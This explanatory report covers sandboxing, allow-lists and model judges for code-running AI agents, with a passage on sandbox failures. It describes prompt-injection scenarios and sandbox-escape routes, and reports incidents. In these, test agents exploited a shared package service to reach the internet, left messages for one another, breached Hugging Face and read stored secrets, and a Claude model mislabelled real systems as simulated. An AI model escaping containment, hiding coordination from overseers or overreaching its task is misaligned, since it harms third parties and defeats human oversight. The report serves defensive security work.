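# Sandboxes, allow-lists and model judges for AI agents that run code and browse the web

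## What agents can do, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with software tools. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, it can also run commands on a computer, edit files, install programs and operate websites, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next one. The most widely used agents write software. Two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work directly on a programmer's files. Google has built an agent into its Chrome browser that clicks and types on web pages.

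Such an agent usually acts with its user's own access rights, so a bad step can destroy or give away anything the user could. Developers limit the damage in three main ways. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit the files, processes and networks that a program can reach. An allow-list names the permitted commands, tools, sites or network destinations, and the software refuses anything else or sends it for review. A model judge is a language model, called separately from the agent, that allows or blocks a proposed action before it runs.

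### The agent loop

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software, called the harness, to run anything. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a description of the available tools to form the prompt. The model then produces either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a command. The harness carries out the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

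In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model first requests a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the prompt, so the model's next input includes the user's request, the earlier tool call and the text of the file. This cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and each one makes the prompt longer, until the harness has to replace the history with a shorter version.

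Many agents have a shell tool, which can run any command. A harness can check which file a call to its own file-reading tool will open, but it can't check a shell command in the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary build command run on a project that depends on a malicious outside package. The package's build script can read the user's private keys without the user or the agent knowing.

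Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack that worked. Overwritten files made up 44% of those cases, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In 42%, the harm extended outside the project the agent was working on. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was recorded. The data could not be recovered in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. Because people file reports when something has gone badly, these figures don't measure how often agents cause harm per task.

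### Indirect prompt injection and the three conditions for data theft

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing build, which means the project's source code can no longer be turned into a working program. While looking into the error, the agent reads a web page that contains an instruction to send the project's secrets file, which holds passwords and access keys, to an outside address.

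This is an indirect prompt injection, in which somebody tries to redirect the agent by planting instructions in content it reads. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) notes that these instructions can appear in user reviews and in third-party content embedded in other pages, as well as on malicious sites.

The attack is possible because the harness appends the page to the same prompt that holds the programmer's request, and the model processes all of it as one stream. In SQL injection, which looks similar, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the field's contents as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security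 Centre, argues that no equivalent cure may ever exist for language models. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV can therefore get a recruiter's screening system to treat it as an order. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged party can trick into using its privileges.

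Developers try to teach models the difference. Codex labels messages with roles that indicate how much weight each should have, and Google trains its Gemini model on known attacks. These methods work better than they used to. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which the company's newest models resisted nearly every planted instruction even without extra safeguards. An OpenAI model followed them far more often. David C's point still holds that training makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not block them.

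A redirected agent still needs the means to do what the attacker wants. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three conditions for data theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. In the failing-build example, these are the secrets file, the web page and the network request. The theft needs all three, so if the agent cannot read the secrets file, or the machine has no route to the attacker's address, the planted instruction fails even when the model obeys it.

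Real products have combined all three unintentionally. Willison's example is a connector that gives agents access to the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read public issues, which any stranger can file, read private repositories, and publish changes where others would see them. Willison lists more than a dozen other products with flaws of this kind, from ChatGPT to Slack, and notes that the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. This is difficult because a loaded image or a link that the user clicks can carry data out, just as an ordinary web request can.

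The trifecta is a test for data theft only. An agent that cannot send data anywhere can still follow a planted instruction to delete files.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Most recorded problems involve no attacker. Zhong and colleagues found prompt injection in 21 of the 290 reports, and an action that did not match what the user wanted in 130. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the model judge the company launched in March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It adapts its examples of what the judge should stop from an internal incident log.

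The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user authorised. In one logged case, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, an agent seeking debugging help started to post a script to a public code-sharing service. Internal material has also leaked to public sites on a much larger scale. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records.

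An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Such mistakes are hard to distinguish from overeagerness. Anthropic describes one deletion of remote code branches as the result of a misinterpreted instruction and, in the next sentence, as overeager.

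The published log entries contain no case of prompt injection. Anthropic instead uses a hypothetical example, nearly identical to the failing build case, in which a file contains an instruction for the agent to post the secrets file to a web address.

The fourth cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. There is no log entry for this cause either, because Anthropic wrote at the time that "we don't currently see this in practice". In September 2026, however, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite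 considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned because it involved biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents don't meet its earlier definition of the fourth cause and look more like extreme overeagerness.

### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

The obvious safeguard is an approval prompt, which shows the user one proposed action and waits for permission. In its original default mode, Claude Code showed one before running a command or changing a file.

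Manual approval can produce many prompts. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody under manual approval. The prompts also give the user little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, where the information is "shallowest". As Zhong and colleagues point out, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

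People who see many approval prompts stop reading them, which the literature calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates alone don't show that users have stopped reading, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that users will push back on something they can follow, although they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. More direct evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

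Researchers outside the AI companies have found the same decline in attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were describing their own behavior. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

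Many users avoid the prompts instead. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed, a setting that programmers call "YOLO mode". At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file that always allowed Codex to launch another instance of Codex in that mode.

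Saved approvals can expose secrets. Claude Code stores its "Don't Ask Again" choices in a settings file on the developer's machine. The security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in copies of that file in public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026).

### Enforced limits and model judgments

If people cannot check every action, software has to, using either ordinary code that applies fixed rules or a model that makes judgments. The code is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. The model is usually right but sometimes wrong. In the failing-build example, a sandbox with no route to the outside address stops the secrets file from leaving, however persuasive the page was. A model judge would compare the request with what the programmer asked for and would probably block it.

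Sandboxes are at the enforced end of this line, and model judges are at the other. Allow-lists belong with sandboxes because ordinary code does the matching, but exact enforcement does not help if the rule describes the wrong thing. A filter that blocks the standard delete command does not stop a Python script from deleting the same file, and Zhong and colleagues count 52 reports of filters that failed because they matched a command's text rather than its effect. Some products combine enforced rules with model judges. Parker describes a design for Chrome in which the browser enforces a list of sites for each task and a model vets proposed additions.

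Telling the agent what not to do is weaker than any of these. In 56 of the 290 reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction from the user, and in 28 of those, the harness had dropped the instruction from the prompt when it shortened a long session.

David C wants designers to put deterministic safeguards first and to assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can call. Willison has held a similar view for longer, and in 2025 called a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failing grade by web security standards. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, remained unconvinced by AI-based protections against injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature".

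The argument for model judges is that fixed rules cannot take intent into account. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one is a leak. Deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it. Strict sandboxes also block legitimate work, including test suites and builds, and users who are blocked often enough turn the sandbox off. Trębacz and colleagues accept that their own judge "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

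By August 2026, Willison (2026) agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a model judge is better than asking people to approve one action after another. Willison still wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's prompt injection results, and raised the case of a project whose test instructions tell the agent to fetch a package that turns out to be malicious. To a judge, fetching that package looks like an ordinary part of running the tests. Running the agent in a sandbox that holds no secrets leaves the package nothing there to steal, even if it isn't recognised as malicious.

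## How a sandbox confines an agent that runs code

A program can open a file or use the network only by making a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the disk, memory and network hardware. A sandbox has the kernel, or something standing in for it, block some of these requests, regardless of why the agent ran the program.

### One command from request to result

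In the failing-build example, the agent might first ask to run the project's tests. The harness starts a small launcher, which sets the limits and then runs the tests under them. The launcher is usually a built-in program called sandbox-exec on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

The tests then read the project's source files, and the kernel checks each request against the limits and allows it. The kernel also lets the tests write a report into the project folder. If a test tries to change a file elsewhere in the user's home folder, the kernel returns an error such as "Operation not permitted", and the file stays as it was.

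A test command usually starts other programs, such as a compiler or a package manager. The kernel gives each new process the same limits as the process that started it. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes these limits as applying to every descendant of a command. A sandbox can therefore limit the malicious build script that Zhong and colleagues describe, because the kernel handles every file access the script attempts.

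Next, a test tries to download something. Claude Code lets the command reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on traffic for approved domains only. On Linux, the command runs in its own network namespace, a private copy of the kernel's network setup that has no connection to the real network. On macOS, the kernel blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Some tools ignore the proxy and try to connect directly, but they fail because they have no other route, according to Anthropic's documentation.

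Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, built a sandbox for Windows, which had no ready equivalent of the macOS and Linux tools. The first prototype changed the settings that network programs read when they start, to send their traffic to a dead address. This blocked network access for Git and most package installers. But any program could ignore the settings and open its own connection, so Wiesen judged the protection "advisory". The current version runs commands under a separate Windows user account, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from that account.

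When the tests finish, their output includes any errors from blocked requests, and the model can then try another approach or request more access. Codex asks for approval when a command needs to use the network or write outside the project. In Claude Code, the model can request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the user or a model judge decides whether to allow this, but if a standing rule already permits the command, the unsandboxed retry runs without a prompt.

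### Operating-system rules

The lightest sandboxes use features of the operating system the agent runs on. macOS has Seatbelt, which enforces a profile listing what a process may do with files, the network and other programs. Codex generates a profile to match the access level the user chose.

Linux divides the work among several features:

- **Bubblewrap** gives a command a restricted view of the computer. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how Codex uses it. Codex presents the entire file system as read-only, then adds the permitted folders back as writable. It also gives the command separate namespaces for users, processes and the network.
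- **Seccomp** filters system calls by type. It can stop a process from opening new network connections, for example, but it can't distinguish one file path from another.
- **Landlock** lets an ordinary program give up its own access to everything outside certain folders, without administrator rights. Codex keeps it as a fallback for systems where bubblewrap doesn't work.

These rules add very little delay. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a sandbox made from such Linux features, aims for a start-up time below 10 milliseconds, because an agent may run a Python command that lasts only 50 milliseconds, too short to justify a container or virtual machine. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the overhead of Claude Code's sandbox as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower.

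The confined program still makes its requests to the user's own kernel, so a malicious program can escape if the kernel has a bug it can exploit.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and keeps it apart from the rest of the machine. A developer can put a whole working environment inside one, including the agent's harness, which the per-command rules leave outside. But containers share the host's kernel, and Podala Narasimha (2026) warns in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a research sandbox that uses a virtual machine for full isolation and containers only when the agent needs the machine's graphics processor, which is awkward to share with a virtual machine.

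gVisor adds a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls itself, so far fewer requests reach the real one. The extra step costs time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads roughly 20% to 40% slower. Neither cost mattered much there, because the language model took between 500 and 3,000 milliseconds to respond. A large software build reads far more files than that deployment did, so the delay could be more noticeable. *Sandlock* also notes that some build tools depend on fine details of system calls that gVisor may not reproduce.

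A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A program that takes over this kernel must still break the monitor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. Traditional virtual machines are slow to start, but newer ones are much smaller and start faster. Kata Containers wraps containers in lightweight virtual machines. Firecracker is a minimal monitor that simulates only a few devices, which leaves less to attack. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, fast enough to give every job its own machine. Amazon uses Firecracker to run customers' code in its Lambda and Fargate services, and according to *SideKernel* (2026), the major commercial platforms that host agent sandboxes use it too.

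Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation and the most work to set up. *SideKernel* rates containers as weaker than small virtual machines but does not rank Seatbelt against either. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but also enforces a detailed policy inside it, so its relative strength depends on the kind of attack.

Strength here means only how hard a sandbox is to break out of. If a user gives a virtual machine a copy of the secrets file and an open internet connection, a planted instruction can lead the agent to send the file to an attacker without breaking out. A strict Seatbelt profile on the user's own computer would protect the file better.

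### A fresh sandbox for each task

A command that stays within the sandbox's limits can still leave something behind, such as an altered script or a background process. Whatever remains can affect the next task run in the same sandbox. Hosted services can avoid this by creating a new sandbox for each task and destroying it afterwards.

Podala Narasimha recommends giving each session its own short-lived sandbox when agents run generated code, because in a sandbox shared by several users, one session can contaminate another. Suppose one user's agent reads a planted instruction and saves a malicious script in a folder of shared tools. Another user's agent could later run the script, which would then have access to the second user's data. With separate sandboxes, the script is deleted when the first session ends. The second agent also has no leftover files from the first user to read or leak.

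Destroying the sandbox does not remove what has already left it. Bad changes that the agent sent to a code repository remain, as do planted instructions that it saved in long-term memory outside the sandbox, so someone still has to review the agent's work.

Fresh sandboxes are practical only if they start quickly. Some systems keep a pool of them running in advance, and *Tracekit Box* relies on Firecracker's short start-up time. In Codex's cloud version, the container has network access during setup so that it can install the software the project depends on. By default, the agent then works without an internet connection.

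Disposable environments are harder to use for work on a personal computer. Wiesen considered Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's throwaway virtual machine, but rejected it because Codex has to work on the user's actual files and with the user's own tools. A separate desktop would need these set up again, and a way to pass changes back. Windows Home also lacks the feature. The local versions of Codex and Claude Code therefore work directly in the user's project folder, where changes remain after the task ends.

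### Claude Code and Codex compared

The local versions of the two agents use the same operating-system features on macOS and Linux, but their defaults differ. The table below is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and two OpenAI guides from mid-2026, *Agent approvals & security* and *Permissions*. MCP servers, which appear in both columns, are add-on programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

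| | Claude Code | Codex |
| :- | :- | :- |
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Can read | The whole computer, apart from a few denied folders | Almost the whole computer |
| Can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project folder, temporary folders and any folders the user adds |
| Protected inside writable folders | The agent's own settings, terminal startup files, some editor settings, and Git's hooks and configuration | The whole .git folder, and the .codex and .agents folders that hold the agent's own files |
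| Network | No direct route; the list of approved domains starts empty | Off |
| Not covered | Built-in file and web tools, MCP servers, hooks, control of the screen | App connectors, MCP servers, browser and screen control |
| If the sandbox can't enforce the limits | Runs commands without it if it cannot start | Refuses to run the command |
| Works directly on Windows | No | Yes |

Both agents can read far more files than they can write to, because developers' tools are spread across the computer and a narrow reading limit would break many of them. A sandboxed command can therefore usually read the user's passwords and access keys. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users who want to protect theirs must name the files or turn on a setting that blocks reading outside the working folder.

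The protected paths prevent less obvious escapes. A command that could edit Claude Code's settings might grant itself more permissions or add a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point, outside the sandbox. Git also has hooks, and a malicious one would do nothing until the user next ran Git in an ordinary terminal, when it would run with the user's full access. Codex makes all of Git's data read-only, so the agent needs approval to record a change in the project's history. Claude Code protects only Git's hooks and configuration, so the agent can record changes by itself. To exempt a single protected path in Claude Code, users have to switch off all the file limits.

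Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run inside the harness and follow separate permission rules, so the file-reading tool can still open a file that the user has blocked for sandboxed commands. MCP servers and hooks are more serious exceptions because they are separate programs with the user's full access. Anthropic therefore says that the command sandbox is not enough by itself for unattended work. It recommends running the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, an open-source package that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to the built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks as well as to shell commands.

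By default, Codex's web search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. The agent can therefore look things up while its commands remain offline, and it is less likely to see an instruction that an attacker recently planted on a web page. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

The first row of the table probably shows the most important difference. Codex enforces limits by default and shows the user an approval prompt when the agent needs to cross them. Claude Code's default protection is now a model judge, and the user has to turn on the sandbox separately. Even with the sandbox turned on, Claude Code by default runs without it if a required component is missing. An organisation can change a setting so that Claude Code doesn't start in that case.

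### Why both files and the network need limits

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the October 2025 post that introduced the sandbox, argues that file limits and network limits each fail without the other.

If a sandbox restricts file access but leaves the network open, the redirected agent in the failing-build example can read the secrets file and send it to the attacker. Write limits don't stop this, because the theft doesn't change any files. A strict read limit would help, but neither product has one by default.

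Suppose the sandbox limits the network but lets commands write anywhere. The network limits apply only to processes inside the sandbox, so the attacker needs to run code outside it. A command could add a line to a terminal startup file or replace a program the user runs every day. The next time the user opens a terminal or runs that program, the planted code runs with an ordinary internet connection. This attack is slower than the first and depends on something the user does later, but it doesn't require a flaw in the kernel.

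The argument follows from how the limits work, and the current documentation also applies it to exceptions. Docker, the most common software for running containers, accepts instructions through a local connection called a socket. If a user opens that socket to sandboxed commands, a command can use Docker to reach the rest of the machine, even though the file and network rules look unchanged. Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits and keep the network limits, but Anthropic advises this only for work that users trust not to widen its own access. A project's settings file can't make this change, so a downloaded project can't turn off the file limits on the computer that opens it.

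The same post reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because Claude Code can run a command without asking if it stays inside the sandbox. The snapshot of agent actions from Trębacz and colleagues suggests a similar reduction at OpenAI.

The 84% figure measures the drop in interruptions. Anthropic describes this reduction as safe, but the post doesn't compare the number of harmful actions with and without the sandbox, or give the number of users. The reduction is also relative to the older mode, in which a person had to approve most commands. Someone who uses a model judge already sees few prompts, so the sandbox would remove fewer of them. That user's main reason to turn on the sandbox is to limit the damage when the judge makes a mistake.

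### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An agent often needs a password or access token to do its work. If the token is inside the sandbox, any program there can read it, and an attacker who steals it can use it from anywhere until someone cancels it. Developers can avoid this by keeping the token outside the sandbox and letting a trusted program use it on the agent's behalf.

Claude Code on the web, the hosted version, does this for Git. Each session runs in an isolated virtual machine, while the user's real GitHub token stays outside. When the agent wants to send its changes to GitHub, the process has four steps:

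1. The Git program inside the sandbox contacts a proxy outside it, using a temporary credential with limited powers.
2. The proxy checks that credential.
3. It then checks the operation itself, for example that the agent is sending changes only to the branch, or line of development, that the session is meant to use.
4. If both checks pass, the proxy adds the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

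Git works normally for the agent. If malicious code takes over the sandbox, it can steal only the temporary credential, and the proxy will still refuse to send changes to another branch. The malicious code could still send bad code to the permitted branch, because the proxy checks where changes are going, not whether they are good. A reviewer has to judge that.

A more general version of this method replaces secrets with meaningless placeholders. Claude Code's local sandbox can give a command a placeholder instead of an access token. When the command sends the placeholder to an approved site, the proxy swaps in the real token. If the command prints or logs the placeholder, the real token doesn't appear.

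Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy must decrypt it to make the swap, and decryption is still an experimental feature. The user must also specify which sites may receive each token, or the proxy will supply it to every approved site. On macOS, the sandbox can't give a command a substitute copy of a credential file, so it blocks the file, and any tool that depends on it stops working. *Tracekit Box* describes a stricter design in which the proxy inserts the real value into only one part of a request, and only for named hosts. The proxy also removes the value from any response that contains it.

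Codex's cloud version handles secrets in the simplest way, by removing them before the agent starts. They are available only during setup, for example to download private packages. This leaves no secrets to steal while the agent runs, but it doesn't help if the agent needs a credential during the task.

### Setup work, broken tools and exceptions

The setup a sandbox needs depends on the operating system. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex can use Seatbelt immediately. On Linux, Claude Code needs two extra packages, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* tells Codex users to install bubblewrap. The Linux distribution Ubuntu 24.04 has a security policy that stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so users may have to add a special rule. On Windows, Codex's stronger sandbox requires administrator rights during setup.

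Sandboxes also make more work for agent developers. *Harness Engineering* found that a built-in sandbox takes thousands of lines of code and is among the most demanding features to build in the agents it examined. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have built-in sandboxes, and Claude Code wraps Anthropic's separate sandbox package. Hermes, one of the largest systems in the study, has no operating-system isolation of its own and relies on outside environments to run its commands. Pi's developers deliberately left out a partial sandbox because they thought users might mistake it for a real security boundary.

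The more persistent problem is that some ordinary tools stop working. Docker doesn't run inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database programs can't connect, even to destinations the user has approved, because they don't use the proxy. On macOS, several widely used command-line tools, including GitHub's own, may fail to verify secure connections. A Git merge fails if it has to replace a protected file.

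Each failure gives the user a reason to loosen the limits. Sometimes a small change is enough, such as allowing one more folder or domain. For a tool like Docker, Claude Code lets the user name commands that always run outside the sandbox, with full access to files and the network. Anthropic warns that this can weaken the sandbox more than it appears to. A Docker Compose command, for example, takes its instructions from a file that is usually in the project folder. The agent can edit that file from inside the sandbox and then run the exempted command, so it effectively controls what the command does outside the sandbox.

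Blocking network access creates similar pressure. Codex's default prevents package installation, one of the most common steps in software work. Course slides from UT Austin include a sample Codex configuration that turns the network on, with a comment that installs fail without it. Codex can limit access to a list of destinations, but this is a separate feature, off by default. A user who changes only the setting on the slide gets unrestricted outbound access.

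Running an agent inside a container can also lead users to remove a layer of protection. Many containers block the features that bubblewrap depends on. In that case, OpenAI suggests making the container the only boundary and giving Codex full access inside it. The container still separates Codex from the host, but a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials. OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted projects.

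According to Wiesen, before Codex had a Windows sandbox, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. A sandbox that blocks too much leaves them with the same choice. OpenAI (2026) describes a policy for its own engineers that requires the sandbox and blocks open-ended internet access, but lets some common, low-risk commands run outside the sandbox without approval. Its examples are commands that only read information, such as the status of a proposed code change. Users can't override the company's requirements, so an engineer with a broken tool can't turn the whole sandbox off.

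## How sandboxes have failed

Most of the sandbox failures that came to light in 2026 didn't depend on a flaw in Seatbelt, bubblewrap or a virtual machine. In some, an agent could write a file that a program outside the sandbox later ran. In the most serious one, agents reached the internet through a service that many sandboxes shared. In several others, somebody had left the network open by mistake, so the agent could use it without breaking out of the sandbox.

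### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

A coding agent's sandbox normally lets the agent write almost anywhere in the project folder, on the assumption that a change there can't affect the rest of the computer. But other programs read that folder too. A code editor searches it for settings, tasks and copies of Python, and runs some of what it finds with the user's full access.

The security firm Pillar Security spent several months looking for weaknesses of this kind in Cursor, Codex and two Google tools, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings. In almost every case, the agent could escape by writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, so it didn't have to break the sandbox itself.

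| Product | Weakness | Vendor's response |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Cursor | An editor extension ran the project's own copy of Python, which the agent could change | Fixed |
| Cursor | The sandbox protected Git's data by folder name, but Git can keep the data under another name | Patched |
| Cursor | Hooks stored in the project folder ran outside the sandbox | Patched |
| Antigravity | The editor ran tasks from a settings file that the agent could write | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
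| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox profile allowed everything that it didn't specifically block | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could send requests to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Codex | A list of safe commands approved a Git command by name and ignored its options | Patched, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |

Project settings have for years contained commands for building and testing the code. This was less of a problem when people wrote and reviewed the settings, but now an agent that has just read a planted instruction can write them too. In the failing-build example, a redirected agent could change one of these settings even without network access, and the planted code would run outside the sandbox when the programmer next opened the project in an editor.

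Claude Code and Codex try to prevent this by protecting certain paths inside the project. The Cursor finding about Git shows how such protection can fail, since a rule about one folder name missed the same data under a different name. A list of protected files also has to include every file that any program on the computer might execute, and each new editor extension can add more such files. Antigravity's macOS profile had a similar problem on a larger scale. It allowed everything by default and blocked particular operations, and Cohen and colleagues describe a list like that as "always one entry short". They recommend denying everything by default instead.

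An agent can also escape the sandbox without changing a file if it can reach Docker's socket, the risk that Anthropic's documentation describes. Pillar found that agents could reach the socket in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Databases, package managers and build servers also often run in the background on a developer's machine, and an agent could escape through any of them in the same way.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but considered the attacks difficult, because they work only if the user is first tricked or trusts a project that contains a planted instruction. That makes it harder to target a specific person, but programmers often download other people's projects, and protecting them from malicious ones is a large part of a sandbox's purpose. Cohen and colleagues list the other five findings as fixed or patched and mention no fix for these two.

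The patches close particular routes. To address the whole class of flaws, Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same limits as the agent, and asking the user before the agent creates or changes a file that can trigger execution. They also want tools to record whether the user, the downloaded project or the agent wrote each file. Pillar sells a product that does this kind of tracking, so it benefits if the problem looks general. The vendors' fixes and advisories are good evidence that the individual flaws were real, but the findings don't measure how often a planted instruction would get an agent to use one.

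### The shared service at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release could hack. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and relied on the test environment to contain them. Between July 11 and July 13, while looking for the answers to the test, the models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

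According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' containers had no direct connection to the internet, but many tasks required extra software. The agents therefore had access to Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's network that fetched software packages and kept copies. OpenAI expected it to carry only packages, but the agents could also store files there, and many of them logged in with the same credential, so they began leaving messages for one another. Artifactory could also send requests to outside addresses, and the agents exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

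This had been going on for two months. Agents in training runs left their first messages in May, and by May 26 some had reached the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed examples of both around that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

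A week later the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaws it knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. The next day, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had found another previously unknown flaw and were on the internet again.

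At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published while the company was still checking for effects on customers, describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software. The agents also got into OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets there on July 19. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

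Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

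When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI investigated further only after a July 19 alert about different activity inside its own network. On July 20, a week after the break-in had ended, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

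OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that research environment and now requires workloads there to run in small virtual machines. High-risk work has two separate layers of network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. It also can't have a route to the internet through another service, except a controlled cache of web content when a task needs one. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day, because much of the intrusion happened over a weekend.

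OpenAI says the monitor it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company made this judgment after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for.

### Poor engineering or a warning about capable models

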